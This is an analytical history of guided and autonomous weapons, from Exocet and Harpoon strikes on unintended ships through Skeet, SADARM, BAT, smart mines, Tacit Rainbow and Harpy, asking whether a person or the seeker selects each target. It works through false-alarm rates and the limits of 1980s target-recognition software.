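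People still disagree about which ship the pilots meant to hit. Rear Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, believed they had probably fired at *Ambuscade*, the first warship they came across. The Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, a situation report sent from *Hermes* about an hour after the attack, named *Hermes* as the target. Brooks agrees with the situation report, partly because *Ambuscade* lay almost directly between the aircraft and the carrier, so the crews of both ships would have seen the missiles coming straight at them. On either account, the pilots had not chosen the *Atlantic Conveyor* as their target.

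By Brooks's figures, the Exocets flew about 10 miles a minute, so the flight lasted no more than three minutes. A ship moving at 15 metres a second covers 2.7 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 23 square kilometres. If other ships were positioned at random, the chance of one being in that circle would be about 2%, even in a busy sea. But warships travel in groups, and Brooks puts *Hermes* only a mile from the *Atlantic Conveyor* when the missiles struck, so the calculation in the table is far too optimistic for an attack on a formation.

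The *Atlantic Conveyor* also had no chaff, because there had been no time to fit launchers before it sailed. Chaff that protects one ship can leave the missile searching for another target, and it may then find an undefended ship nearby. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's (1986) summary, Soviet naval writers concluded that chaff had saved *Hermes* but led to the loss of the merchant ship, and that every ship needed some means of defending itself. The US Department of the Navy's *Lessons of the Falklands* (1983) noted that the British had used chaff extremely heavily, and that merchant ships had little or no defence.

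Five days later the Argentines fired their last air-launched Exocet, again hoping to hit a carrier. According to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*, the seeker picked up the frigate HMS *Avenger* instead, and chaff then drew the missile away into the sea.

### The Jagvivek

On 12 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, an F/A-18 from the carrier USS *Constellation* fired a Harpoon with no explosive at an old hulk. The missile instead struck the *Jagvivek*, a 550-foot Indian freighter bound for Singapore, near the radio room and killed a member of the crew. Unlike the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a British ship on military service, the *Jagvivek* had no part in any conflict.

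The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) quoted the Navy as saying that the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path "to guide on it instead of the original target". A Navy spokesman said the aircraft had launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships. He did not know whether the pilot had seen the impact.

The Navy said that the freighter had strayed into a closed area. It had given notice of the exercise four days earlier and broadcast warnings by radio. The captain, P. M. Mirchandani, told reporters that he had been steering a course the Navy gave him, and that the missile range had told him he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the missile hit. The Navy promised to investigate his account along with the rest of the incident. A freighter travelling at 7 metres a second, a reasonable speed, covers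 about 17 kilometres in 40 minutes, so the all-clear could have been correct when the range gave it but of little use by the time of the launch.

The conditions were much easier than those of a war. The target was a hulk and presumably not trying to escape, and nobody was jamming the missile or firing chaff. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean, and the spokesman said it was standard practice to search the area for ships and aircraft before firing. At 684 miles an hour, the Harpoon would have flown for less than six minutes even at its full nominal range of 65 miles. The people running the exercise knew exactly where the target was, but they either did not know where the freighter was or did not act on that information.

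### Whose choice it was

In both cases the crews were aiming at a particular target or group of ships, but the seeker locked on to something else, or to a ship in the group that they had not individually chosen. DeMeis counted long-range anti-ship missiles as autonomous because they needed no help after firing, but a missile can meet that definition whether the crew or the seeker selected the ship.

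One view is that the person chose the target, and that hitting another vessel is a miss. The crew knows of a specific ship, works out where it will be and sends a missile there. If that is the only ship in the basket, the seeker can only find it or find nothing, so the crew has chosen the target just as a Maverick pilot does by locking on before firing. The attack on the *Eilat* fits this description well, as would most short-range shots at a lone warship in an empty sea.

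The other view is that the weapon selects the target whenever the basket contains more than one object, because once the crew has done everything it can, the seeker's way of comparing echoes determines which object the missile attacks. In the *Atlantic Conveyor* attack, the outcome depended on chaff and on which ship was side-on, neither of which the pilots controlled. They may have selected *Hermes*, but that selection no longer had much effect once the missiles came out of the chaff and began to search again.

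On this second view, a Harpoon fired with the same settings at the same hulk would count as steering to a human's target one day and as selecting its own the next, only because a freighter had sailed by. That is unsatisfactory for sorting weapons into types. It is less of a problem for working out what happened in a particular attack, since the seeker's share of the target selection can vary greatly with how the crew uses the missile.

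The crew's choice of target depends on what other ships are nearby, which the crew usually can't see, even when it has good information about the target itself. It would be fairer to say that the choice holds with some probability. In the quiet sea of the table, a missile fired from 100 kilometres would have only the target in its basket about 99 times in 100, compared with about 8 times in 100 for one fired from 450 kilometres in the busy sea. US policy later treated such missiles as semi-autonomous on roughly these grounds, provided that the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the basket.

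Whether a person selected the target also depends heavily on how broadly their choice is defined. If the Argentine pilots chose "the British carrier group", as Blaker's answer implies, the missiles did hit part of what they chose. No similar argument would excuse the strike on the *Jagvivek*. But the larger the group, the less it means to say that a person selected the target, because a crew that could name the whole enemy fleet as its target could describe almost any hit as intended.

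A better seeker does not resolve the disagreement either. The Tomahawk's passive receiver was meant to make the missile less likely to attack a freighter, but it did so by having the missile do part of the identification that a person would otherwise have done. A seeker that could reliably pick out one class of warship among ten vessels would make fewer mistakes than the Exocet's, but it would also do more of the selecting.

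### Wasp and the choice of a tank

The US Air Force tried to use lock-on after launch against tanks. *Hughes AGM-124 Wasp* traces the Wasp to a 1975 programme for attacking armour over wide areas. Boeing and Hughes received development contracts in 1979, and the Air Force chose the Hughes design. Each missile weighed 57 kilograms (about 125 pounds) and had folding wings so that an aircraft could carry many in a pod.

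The pilot was to fire ten or more missiles at once from up to 10 kilometres away, toward a place where enemy armour had been detected. They would follow a programmed path to the area. Each would then use its seeker, either a heat sensor or a radar with a wavelength of a few millimetres, to identify a vehicle and home in on it.

The seeker's task was much harder on land than at sea, where a ship is usually the only large object on a flat surface. A tank may be next to trees, buildings, rocks and trucks, many of which also reflect radar or give off heat. Distance was less of a problem. At 240 metres a second, a missile would cover 10 kilometres in about 42 seconds, and a tank moving at 10 metres a second would travel only about 400 metres in that time.

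The pilot also did not intend each missile to hit a particular tank. If ten missiles each picked one of ten tanks at random, without coordination, they would on average hit between six and seven different tanks, because some missiles would pick the same one. More importantly, the pilot had chosen only a place and a group of vehicles, and the seekers were to pick the individual targets, so it makes little sense to ask whether the basket contained only the intended vehicle.

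Hughes began testing the radar seeker in 1981 and first flew a prototype early in 1983. The Air Force had planned to start production in 1987 but ended the programme in October 1983. The former Air Force general who spoke to DeMeis said that Wasp's features were desirable and workable, but that lock-on after launch had made it too expensive. A pilot who locks on before launch can find and identify the target himself, so the missile needs only a tracker. Every Wasp needed a seeker that could find a tank without the pilot, and an aircraft was to fire ten or more of the missiles in a single attack.

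Navigation, by contrast, was getting cheaper. The general pointed to low-cost gyroscopes fixed directly to a weapon's body, which would let the weapon navigate to an area and acquire a target after launch without the pilot having to point his aircraft at it. He suggested putting the gyroscopes in a free-falling dispenser that would scatter several heat-sensing munitions, called Skeets, over a group of tanks.

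## Submunitions built to find tanks nobody had seen

The Skeet was one of several smart submunitions in development in the 1980s. Such submunitions can be released from a missile, a rocket, an artillery shell or a dispenser dropped from an aircraft. *Precision Guided Munitions*, published in Australian Aviation in 1984, noted that until then each guided weapon could hit only one target. A single dispenser held 40 Skeets and could in theory destroy 40 vehicles.

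GAO's *Wide Area Antiarmor Munitions* (1983), a review of three Air Force projects including the Wasp, explained that pilots had to be able to release such weapons without seeing the target, either from a distance or while flying very low. Releasing them this way was meant to help the aircraft survive.

### Why unguided bomblets were not enough

Air forces could already attack many vehicles at once with cluster bombs, which scatter bomblets at random over a wide area. Some bomblets land on the roofs of vehicles, where a tank's armour is thinner.

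But the bomblets were small. According to *Technology Issues*, they could stop a tank only by hitting a weak part of the roof over the engine and turret, which might be as little as 1 square metre out of 15. A typical pattern put one bomblet on every 20 square metres of ground, so the chance of hitting that square metre was about 5%. Roughly half the tanks would be hit somewhere on the roof, but usually where a bomblet did little harm.

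A denser pattern would not have helped much. For an even chance of hitting the weak square metre, the bomb would have to scatter its bomblets about 14 times as densely, and nearly all the extra ones would fall on the empty ground between tanks. A sensor offered a way to avoid this waste and to aim for a particular part of the vehicle. An air force that needed fewer munitions could also send fewer aircraft.

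### Munitions that fire from above

The simpler kind of smart submunition, the sensor-fuzed munition, sweeps a sensor over the ground as it falls and fires at a vehicle if the sensor detects one. It cannot steer toward the vehicle. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies for NATO's Follow-On Forces Attack Concept* (1986) describes the two main American designs, the Air Force's Skeet and the Army's SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor).

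An aircraft drops a dispenser, which opens and releases canisters that each hold four Skeets. A parachute steadies each canister. At a set height, a rocket motor spins the canister, and the Skeets fly outward, still spinning, in arcs about 100 metres long. The spin sweeps each Skeet's fixed infrared sensor across the ground. When the sensor detects something like the hot engine compartment of a tank, the warhead explodes and turns a metal plate into a fast-moving slug, called an explosively formed penetrator. The slug hits the target from above.

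The original Skeet sensed only one infrared wavelength band, and the flash of one Skeet firing could set off others nearby. Engineers solved this with a sensor that compares two bands to estimate temperature, which lets it distinguish a warm engine from the much hotter flash of an explosion or a flare. In a September 1985 test, a machine tossed four Skeets over tanks. All four hit, and the testers judged that three of the hits would have put the tank out of action. Van Atta, Cook and colleagues (2003) note in *Transformation and Transition*, their history of Pentagon research projects, that a Skeet that finds no target still explodes after a fixed time.

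SADARM comes out of an artillery shell or a rocket and descends on a parachute that makes it rotate. It carries an infrared sensor and a small radar with a wavelength of a few millimetres. The sensors point 30 degrees away from straight down, so as the munition turns and falls, the spot they point at spirals inward. The search covers a circle about 150 metres across, which at that angle means it must begin at a height of about 130 metres. SADARM aims for the middle of the tank, where the turret is.

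The slug from either weapon does most of its damage by knocking fragments off the inside of the armour, and these are likely to kill the crew. If the tank is empty, as when a train is carrying it to the front, the slug might do little more than make a small hole that a workshop could patch.

### Munitions that glide and home

A terminally guided submunition steers itself into the vehicle. After release from its carrier, it falls to a height of several hundred metres and begins to glide. It may glide for several kilometres while its seeker swings from side to side across a track 500 to 1,000 metres wide. When the seeker detects an object with the characteristics of a tank, the submunition homes on it. On impact, it detonates a shaped charge, which concentrates the explosive force into a narrow jet.

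The Office of Technology Assessment described this as target detection more than target recognition, because the seeker had to find only one kind of object. Automatic target recognition, in which software sorts objects into several types, was harder.

The US Army's BAT (brilliant anti-armor submunition), an unpowered glider about a metre long, began as a secret project in 1984. *Educating Our Bullets* (Arnone, 1998), an Army officer's study of such weapons, explains that BAT first uses sound to find a moving group of armoured vehicles, then an infrared sensor to pick one of them.

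The table compares the two kinds of smart submunition with the bomblets they were meant to improve on. The costs are representative figures from *Technology Issues*.

| | Cluster bomblet | Sensor-fuzed munition | Terminally guided submunition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | None | Simple infrared or radar sensor, swept by the munition's rotation | More complex seeker that also supplies steering signals |
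| Area searched | None | A circle about 150 m across (SADARM) | A track 500 to 1,000 m wide and up to several kilometres long |
| Warhead | Small shaped charge | Explosively formed penetrator, fired from above | Larger shaped charge, set off on impact |
| Cost of one | $100 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of a 1,000-pound load | $20,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

A shaped charge can cut through about ten times as much ordinary steel as an explosively formed penetrator of the same diameter, but newer kinds of armour stop the shaped charge more easily. Buying both would make it harder for Soviet designers to protect their tanks against either.

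The more expensive munitions need very effective sensors to justify their price. If bomblets stop about 5% of the tanks in an area, a load of Skeets at ten times the price has to stop about half of them to cost the same per tank. A load of terminally guided submunitions costs 50 times as much as the bomblets, so it could not match their cost per tank even by destroying every tank in that area. It would have to find tanks over a much larger area. This rough comparison leaves out the cost of the aircraft and missiles that carry the weapons. Including it would favour the more expensive munitions, since fewer loads would be needed.

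### Assault Breaker

In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Assault Breaker programme to show that a complete system could work. An aircraft flying behind friendly lines would use radar to detect moving vehicles deep in enemy territory. A centre on the ground would combine the radar picture with other information, and people there would decide what to attack. A missile would fly toward the vehicles on inertial guidance while the radar tracked both the missile and the vehicles and sent the missile corrections. The missile would then open above the vehicles and release its submunitions in a pattern matching the formation's shape.

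DARPA tried two missiles and two kinds of submunition, the Skeet and a terminally guided one made by General Dynamics, in 14 test flights. None showed every function working. In three flights, every function the testers tried worked, and in one of those the submunitions hit several targets. That was probably the last test, in late 1982. Van Atta and colleagues report that five of the General Dynamics submunitions hit five parked tanks in that test, one each. The Skeets hit nothing in the final tests.

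*Technology Issues* reports that all 14 missiles launched successfully, but the submunitions' descent after release went entirely right in only two of the ten flights that tested it. No flight included an attack on a moving vehicle, although the programme was created to attack moving columns.

The test conditions were also favourable. The weather was clear, the background was plain, and the testers had made the targets give off more heat than usual. Soviet tanks were generally harder to detect than American ones, and Central Europe has more fog, rain and vegetation than an American desert range.

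DARPA had achieved its stated aim of showing that each stage could work, but it had not shown that the Army could expect all of them to work together. General Donald Keith, the head of Army research, told Congress in 1981 that the technology for the submunitions existed, but that nobody had yet packed a seeker and a warhead into something small enough, ejected it from a missile and had it find a target. Congressional staff doubted that so much work remained, but the Army's version took about twenty more years to deliver.

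### Why the sensors make mistakes

Like the Wasp's seeker, these sensors had to distinguish a tank from other things that give off heat or reflect radar. Engineers call the unwanted signals clutter. A tank stands out fairly well on an open road, but woods and towns produce far more clutter. *Technology Issues* concluded that if Soviet units assembled in towns, attacking them with these munitions would be very difficult.

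Low cloud and fog, which are common in Central Europe, interfere with infrared sensors more than with radar. Rain affects both, and dry snow can produce so much clutter that the tank's signal is lost. A terminally guided submunition starts searching from about a kilometre up, so it has to search through more cloud than a Skeet does. A commander who knew this could move his tanks in poor visibility and halt them when the weather cleared.

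The enemy could also hide the tanks or build decoys. Soviet troops already practised covering vehicles with nets and fresh branches. A two-band infrared sensor could reject a flare, but an object with roughly the temperature and heat output of a tank engine might fool it. The US Army's vulnerability laboratory estimated that such a decoy would need about a kilowatt, which a small camping-stove propane bottle could supply for several hours. Radar decoys were harder to make, because simple metal reflectors would not fool a good sensor and a convincing decoy would have to be close to a full-scale model. A jammer could instead broadcast signals that looked like echoes from a tank.

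Most of these measures had drawbacks. Branches piled on top of a tank hide it from above but make it easier to see from the front, which matters close to the fighting. Smoke and metal chaff work only if the crew has enough warning. *Technology Issues* argued that a countermeasure should be judged by how much money the Soviet Union would have to spend on it or how much military effectiveness it would lose, not just by whether it was possible. That seems right, but some countermeasures were cheap, since a propane bottle costs much less than a $50,000 submunition.

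Because a sensor detected targets without human intervention, the same chapter raised the "obvious possibility" that an enemy could fool the weapon. A Skeet fires as soon as the signal fits, even if the hot object is a stove that a person watching through a camera might recognize. The complete study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Technology for NATO* (1987), expressed less concern about getting the technology to work than about how combinations of systems would perform against realistic countermeasures, and it called for more testing.

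### A false-alarm example

A sensor can miss a tank, or it can raise a false alarm by reacting to something else. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. How serious false alarms are depends heavily on what is on the ground.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor detects 80% of tanks and wrongly reacts to 5% of other hot objects, such as trucks, stoves and sunlit rocks. Suppose also that the sensors examine each object once and that there are enough submunitions to attack everything that sets off a sensor. If the area contains 10 tanks and 100 other hot objects, the submunitions attack an average of 8 tanks and 5 other objects. If all but 2 of the tanks have driven away, the submunitions attack an average of 1.6 tanks and still attack 5 other objects.

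About 62% of the attacks are on tanks in the first case but only 24% in the second, even though the sensor is equally accurate, because there are fewer tanks to detect and just as many things to mistake for them. Even a 5% error rate leads to about five mistaken attacks in each case, because it applies to all 100 of the other objects.

Making the sensor more sensitive might raise detection from 80% to 90% and false alarms from 5% to 15%. The munition could instead carry two sensors of the original quality and attack only when both react. If their errors were unrelated, it would detect 64% of tanks (80% of 80%) and react to 0.25% of other objects (5% of 5%).

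| Sensor | Tanks present | Tanks attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are on tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Original | 2 | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |
| More sensitive | 10 | 9 | 15 | 38% |
| More sensitive | 2 | 1.8 | 15 | 11% |
| Two sensors that must agree | 10 | 6.4 | 0.25 | 96% |
| Two sensors that must agree | 2 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 84% |

The last two rows help explain why SADARM has both infrared and radar, but they overstate the benefit of combining them. A truck is hot and reflects radar, so if it causes a false detection in one sensor, it is more likely to cause one in the other. The second sensor also adds cost and may make the munition less reliable.

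Assault Breaker revealed little about false alarms because, with five tanks on a plain background and almost nothing else to attack, even a poor sensor would hit mostly tanks.

Arnone describes computer simulations with similar results. In one, six submunitions searched for a missile launcher parked among civilian vehicles, imagined as school buses. Submunitions that would attack any vehicle destroyed the launcher in 70% of the runs, but there was a 93% chance that they would also hit civilian vehicles. In another, more advanced submunitions were programmed to attack only an anti-aircraft missile launcher, which was not there. Of these, 16% destroyed another vehicle that they had misidentified as the launcher. These results depend on assumptions about sensors that did not yet exist, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that some of the weapons attacked other vehicles when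 their intended target was absent.

### Who selected the tank?

As with the Wasp, a commander chooses a group of vehicles and each submunition selects one of them. There is a good case that the commander still selected the target. He knows that enemy tanks are on a certain road and wants to destroy them, and he does not care which submunition hits which tank. Gunners who fire a barrage at a column don't choose individual vehicles either, and few people would say that their shells select targets. The Office of Technology Assessment presented this arrangement as a practical advantage, because a pilot would need to look only for an array of vehicles and would not have to find and attack each one separately.

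The comparison with a barrage holds less well for objects outside the column. Shells aimed accurately at the road will miss a farmer driving a tractor 300 metres away, but a gliding submunition that searches a track 1,000 metres wide may detect the tractor's hot engine and steer toward it. A road 10 metres wide covers only 1% of that track, so nearly all the ground the seeker searches was of no particular interest to the commander.

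As with an anti-ship missile and its acquisition basket, the commander's choice determines what the weapon attacks only if the sensor's search area contains nothing else it could mistake for a target. But a ship's crew usually has a particular vessel in mind, so it can say afterwards that the missile hit the wrong one. A commander who sends 40 Skeets against a column has no particular tank in mind, so he can say that a Skeet hit something outside the column, but not that it hit the wrong tank.

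A submunition is more likely to find the intended vehicles if the search area is small and the sighting is recent. A circle 150 metres across, placed on a road where a column was driving a minute earlier, probably contains little except the column. The Army's ATACMS missile, which grew out of Assault Breaker, was to take about three minutes to reach its target, and its designers left out the radio link for corrections because of cost and technical problems. A column moving at 10 metres a second travels 1.8 kilometres in that time. *Technology Issues* cited an analysis which found that leaving out the link would not severely reduce the missile's effectiveness. That finding concerns how many tanks the missile would destroy and does not show whether the vehicles it found would be the ones the commander had chosen.

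BAT also uses a sensor to find the group. If the original column has turned off the road and another is passing nearby, BAT may follow the sound of the second one, in which case the commander has chosen little more than a type of target, moving armoured vehicles, and a general area.

Arnone called a weapon "guided" if an operator selected the individual target and "smart" if it searched for, detected and attacked targets without an operator. By this definition SADARM is smart, even though a person decides where to fire it. He advised the Army to be clear about who or what was deciding to attack, and to use smart weapons only where friendly troops were not at risk.

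But he also proposed that a submunition that could not find its assigned type of target should attack the next target it detected rather than be wasted. In the simulation with no launcher, this raised the share of submunitions that destroyed something from 16% to 25%, while 15% attacked natural features. If a commander had assigned an anti-aircraft launcher as the target and none was there, the submunition would have attacked whatever military vehicle it found, or possibly a natural feature. It is hard to say that the commander selected that target, although he would probably have preferred this to wasting the munition.

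### Mines that wait for a target

A commander who fires submunitions at a column knows, or at least believes, that the column exists. Someone who lays a mine chooses a place and a kind of target but often doesn't know what will come past, so later events determine what the mine attacks.

An ordinary anti-tank mine destroys a vehicle that drives over it. A smart mine can detect and attack a tank some distance away, so it can be hidden beside a road and still cover it. The US Air Force's ERAM (extended-range antiarmor mine) was to be packed nine to a dispenser and come down by parachute. When a tank approached, a ground-vibration sensor would switch on the main electronics. Three microphones would then track the vehicle, and their combined signals would show its position, speed and direction, and whether it was a tank or something less valuable. When the tank was at its closest, the mine would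 turn and fire a Skeet in an arc over it. The Skeet would search for the engine and fire down at the roof.

Each ERAM had two Skeets and could attack vehicles up to 60 metres away in any direction. It also had three grenades, which it would throw when its sensors detected people approaching. The grenades were presumably meant to stop soldiers from clearing the mines, but the sensors described could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

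The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979, already worked in a similar way. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. The mine listened for submarines and did not respond to surface ships. When it detected a submarine within range, it released the torpedo, which searched for the submarine and homed on it with its own sonar. CAPTOR could therefore attack submarines that would have passed too far away to be threatened by a traditional mine, which explodes where it lies.

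A sea mine's target was easier to distinguish, because a submarine makes a distinctive sound and very few things in deep water resemble one, whereas a road may carry trucks, tractors and buses as well as tanks. Both weapons could wait for a long time. A commander using a Skeet dropped from an aircraft has to know what is on the road for the next minute or so, but one using a mine has to predict what will pass during the whole time it is active, including after the front line has moved and his own vehicles are using the road. Designers could limit that time. The simpler mines that the US Army and Air Force were scattering from shells and aircraft in the 1980s destroyed themselves after a preset period.

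### Which of these weapons entered service

In 1983, GAO considered ERAM and the Wasp promising but risky, and wanted the Air Force to prove the technology before spending heavily on either. The weapons' estimated cost had already risen by about $6.3 billion. Neither entered service. The Air Force tested a prototype of ERAM and then dropped the mine for budgetary reasons. The Army later fielded a similar mine, the Hornet, which soldiers set up by hand. CAPTOR remained in service for about two decades, but the Navy never used it in war.

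The Skeet entered service in the 1990s, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. An American B-52 bomber first used it in combat in April 2003, against a column of Iraqi tanks south of Baghdad, and Saudi-led forces later used it in Yemen. By 2003, aircraft that its designers had never considered could drop it, because the Air Force had turned its long-range bombers to conventional attack after the Cold War.

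SADARM took longer than planned because the parts had to fit into a narrower shell than the one the Army had first used. In a 1994 test at about 15 kilometres, 26 submunitions scored 11 hits. The Army cancelled the rocket version that year but continued with the artillery shell. In a 1997 Army exercise, it took 220 SADARM shells to defeat 100 armoured vehicles, compared with 3,600 ordinary bomblet shells. American gunners fired SADARM in Iraq in 2003, and StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2003) reported that it had worked much better than the older bomblets, but gave no figures. An after-action report reproduced by StrategyPage recommended that the artillery reconsider how to use SADARM.

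The terminally guided submunitions did worst. One that the United States was developing with Britain, France and West Germany never entered service. The US Army received small numbers of another, BAT, from 2002, inside ATACMS missiles, but did not fire any in Iraq. The ATACMS missiles it used there each carried about 900 unguided bomblets, effective against people and unarmoured vehicles over a square kilometre. In 2003 the Army cancelled the missile that carried BAT.

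Van Atta and colleagues attribute the delays partly to engineering and partly to the services. Assault Breaker required the Army to depend on an Air Force radar and the Air Force to spend money on finding targets for the Army. Both preferred to buy tanks, helicopters and fighters. The radar aircraft and the missile entered service and were used in the 1991 Gulf War, but as separate systems, and the missile had no anti-tank submunitions.

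From 2002 the Army tested a version of BAT called Viper Strike, which it dropped from a drone. Viper Strike kept BAT's airframe but had a laser seeker in place of the sensors that searched for tanks, so a person again had to mark the target.

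## Weapons that search an area and recognise targets

A Skeet searches briefly, usually over ground where someone has recently seen vehicles. A loitering munition circles or patrols an area, waiting for a target to appear or for someone to choose one, and some can do this for hours. The crew can therefore launch it before there is anything in the area to attack.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. It has no time to search for a target, so its crew has to fire it at a particular radar. Israel's Harpy, a small drone with a warhead, can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it has at least 2.7 hours to search for a radar that nobody has located. Its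 seeker does not have to be more sophisticated than a missile's.

The extra time makes a weapon more likely to find its target, but also more likely to mistake something else for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy radar comes on in the area about once an hour, and a similar radar that the seeker could mistake for it comes on about once every ten hours. During a flight of four and a half minutes, there is a 7% chance that an enemy radar comes on and less than a 1% chance that a similar one does. Over 2.7 hours, the chances are 93% and 24%. The formula is the same as for other ships near an anti-ship missile's target, with time in place of area.

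### Waiting for a radar to come back on

North Vietnamese crews defeated radar-homing missiles by switching their radars off, which left the missiles with no signal to follow. The National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow* describes a 1980s American missile meant to overcome this. Bombers or fighters would release swarms of Tacit Rainbows ahead of the main attack. Each would fly to a programmed area and attack when it detected a radar. If the radar shut down, the missile would keep patrolling until the radar came back on or the fuel ran out.

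Even without hitting anything, the swarm could protect the aircraft behind it, because a radar that stays off can't guide weapons at them. Air Power Australia called Tacit Rainbow a "harassment weapon". A commander might sensibly send it to an area where he suspected radars but had not located any.

A radar is easier to recognise than a tank because it transmits a signal. A receiver can measure the signal's frequency and the length and spacing of its pulses, then compare them with a stored list. The Tacit Rainbow missile was to search for emitters that planners had programmed into it, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991). It would select an individual radar from the types people had chosen in advance.

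A match identifies the type of transmitter but not who is using it or what is next to it. The reference page *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* states that the missile would attack only after identifying a radar as non-friendly. Such identification would be difficult if both sides had bought the same model of radar.

The Air Force gave Northrop the development contract for the Tacit Rainbow missile in 1981, with a target cost of about $111 million, and expected it to finish by July 1983. The Air Force kept the programme secret. By 1983 it knew the design did not meet the specification, but it continued. It did not issue a clear statement of what the missile had to do until 1985. A new agreement in 1986 capped the government's share of the development cost at $372 million. Northrop passed the cap in early 1989 and had to pay the rest itself. *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* attributes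 the overruns mainly to the seeker's software.

The Navy withdrew in April 1989. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991) found that the missile had been unreliable in tests and that the Air Force was preparing to produce it without having flown the production version. The Secretary of Defense cancelled it in December 1990. The museum attributes the cancellation to the budget, and the full programme would have cost about $4 billion by 2000. GAO's findings suggest that the missile was also not ready. The West German firm Dornier worked on a similar drone but never developed a satisfactory seeker, and the project ended in 1994.

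The Harpy did enter service. Israel Aerospace Industries first tested it in 1989, and Israel later sold it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz believed it was the only loitering munition in service that selected its own targets. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a sales page, describes it as "fully autonomous" and says a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is.

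The same manufacturer's related weapon, the Harop, also carries a camera, which a remote operator uses to choose the target. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) lists "Harpy/Harop" as a single entry for each country reported to have bought or used either, so it does not show which countries had a weapon that chose its own targets.

### How software recognises a vehicle

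Tanks do not transmit an identifying signal, so a weapon searching for them has to recognise them in some other way. In the 1980s, automatic target recognition software typically first detected regions that stood out, such as warm patches in an infrared picture. It then measured features of each region, such as its length, its width and the position of its hottest part, and compared them with stored descriptions, or templates, of particular vehicles. If the best match scored above a set threshold, the software reported a target or, in a weapon acting alone, started an attack.

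From the side, software can distinguish a tank with its engine at the back from a truck of about the same length with its engine at the front by the position of the hot spot, if it can tell which way each is facing. From straight ahead, both appear as warm patches about three metres wide, and the software cannot measure their length. It therefore needs templates for many different angles.

*Technology Issues*, the 1987 congressional chapter that reviewed the submunition tests, describes this as a special problem with mobile targets. Fixed targets were also difficult because snow and foliage changed their appearance. The software had to analyse a complex image in the short time before the weapon arrived, on a computer small enough to fit in a missile. A cruise missile would need a larger generator and a cooling system to support the sensor and computer.

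The chapter reported that no laboratory effort or prototype had yet proved reliable enough to justify a purchase. Critics thought the obstacles were fundamental and "may prove insurmountable". But according to the chapter, there was no other practical way for a non-nuclear missile to hit a bridge or bunker at long range, because a radio link to a human operator would be hard to maintain.

Five years later, *Autonomous Weapons* (Haystead 1992), an article in the trade magazine *Defense Electronics*, was more optimistic. It reported that the technology now existed for weapons that would find, identify and attack targets without a person. Lou Montulli of the manufacturer Martin Marietta told the magazine that a computer needed enough information to calculate "a probability threshold for action".

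As with false alarms, the probability depends partly on what is in the area. The sensor in the false-alarm example is 16 times as likely to react to a tank (80%) as to another hot object (5%). The odds that an object is a tank after the sensor reacts are:

*odds after = odds before × 16*

If half the objects in the area are tanks, the odds that an object is a tank are 1 to 1 before the first look and 16 to 1 after it, a probability of 94%. If only one object in 100 is a tank, the odds after the first look are 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. A second, completely independent look with the same result would multiply the odds by 16 again.

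| Share of objects that are tanks | Probability of a tank after one reaction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 11 | 62% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 98% |

A weapon with a threshold of 90% would attack after one reaction in the first case, two in the second and three in the third. To calculate this, the computer needs an estimate of how many of the objects are tanks. Someone who has just watched a column drive past can give a reasonable estimate, but it is largely a guess when the weapon is sent to search an area where nobody has seen any tanks.

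A weapon that can loiter has an advantage because it has time for more looks, but the looks are rarely independent. A decoy that resembles a tank from one side probably resembles it from the other, so the figures in the third column of the table are too optimistic if the enemy has built good decoys.

### Showing the pilot or attacking

The same software can point out possible targets to a person instead of attacking them. The US Air Force planned to use it this way in LANTIRN (Low Altitude Navigation and Targeting Infrared for Night), whose targeting pod found targets from four to eight miles away and could pass them to a Maverick missile. *Technology Issues* warned that the Air Force might drop the recogniser because it was not reliable enough. It noted that a missile acting alone would need an even better recogniser, since with LANTIRN the pilot made the decision to fire.

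The Air Force left it out, and the pods went to the 1991 Gulf War without it. That summer the service began a new trial under the more modest name of automatic target cueing. According to Haystead, the cuer fitted on two circuit cards. It compared the infrared picture with stored images, then put a T beside tanks and a V beside other vehicles on the pilot's display. It did not have to identify the model of tank, because the pilot could use his own judgement and knowledge of the situation.

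In the false-alarm example, with 10 tanks and 100 other hot objects, the software marks 8 tanks and 5 other objects. A pilot using it as a cueing aid has 13 marks to check instead of 110 objects. If he correctly identifies the 8 tanks and four of the five other objects, he attacks one wrong object. A weapon that attacked everything the software marked would attack all five wrong objects.

This assumes that the pilot really checks. He sees much the same infrared picture as the software, from several miles away, possibly at night and under fire. If he fires at anything with a T beside it, the result is nearly the same as letting the software act alone. He may also overlook the two tanks the software failed to mark. The Air Force planned flight tests in early 1992 to measure how the cuer affected pilots' workload and how much it helped them.

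### Bombs with a picture of the target

The Air Force was also testing recognition in a weapon with no pilot to check the result. *Technology Issues* had suggested that the least risky approach was to give the software a narrow task, such as finding a bridge after someone had entered its type, number of spans and orientation. By 1992 the Air Force had fitted an infrared seeker of this kind to a glide bomb with a range of five or six miles.

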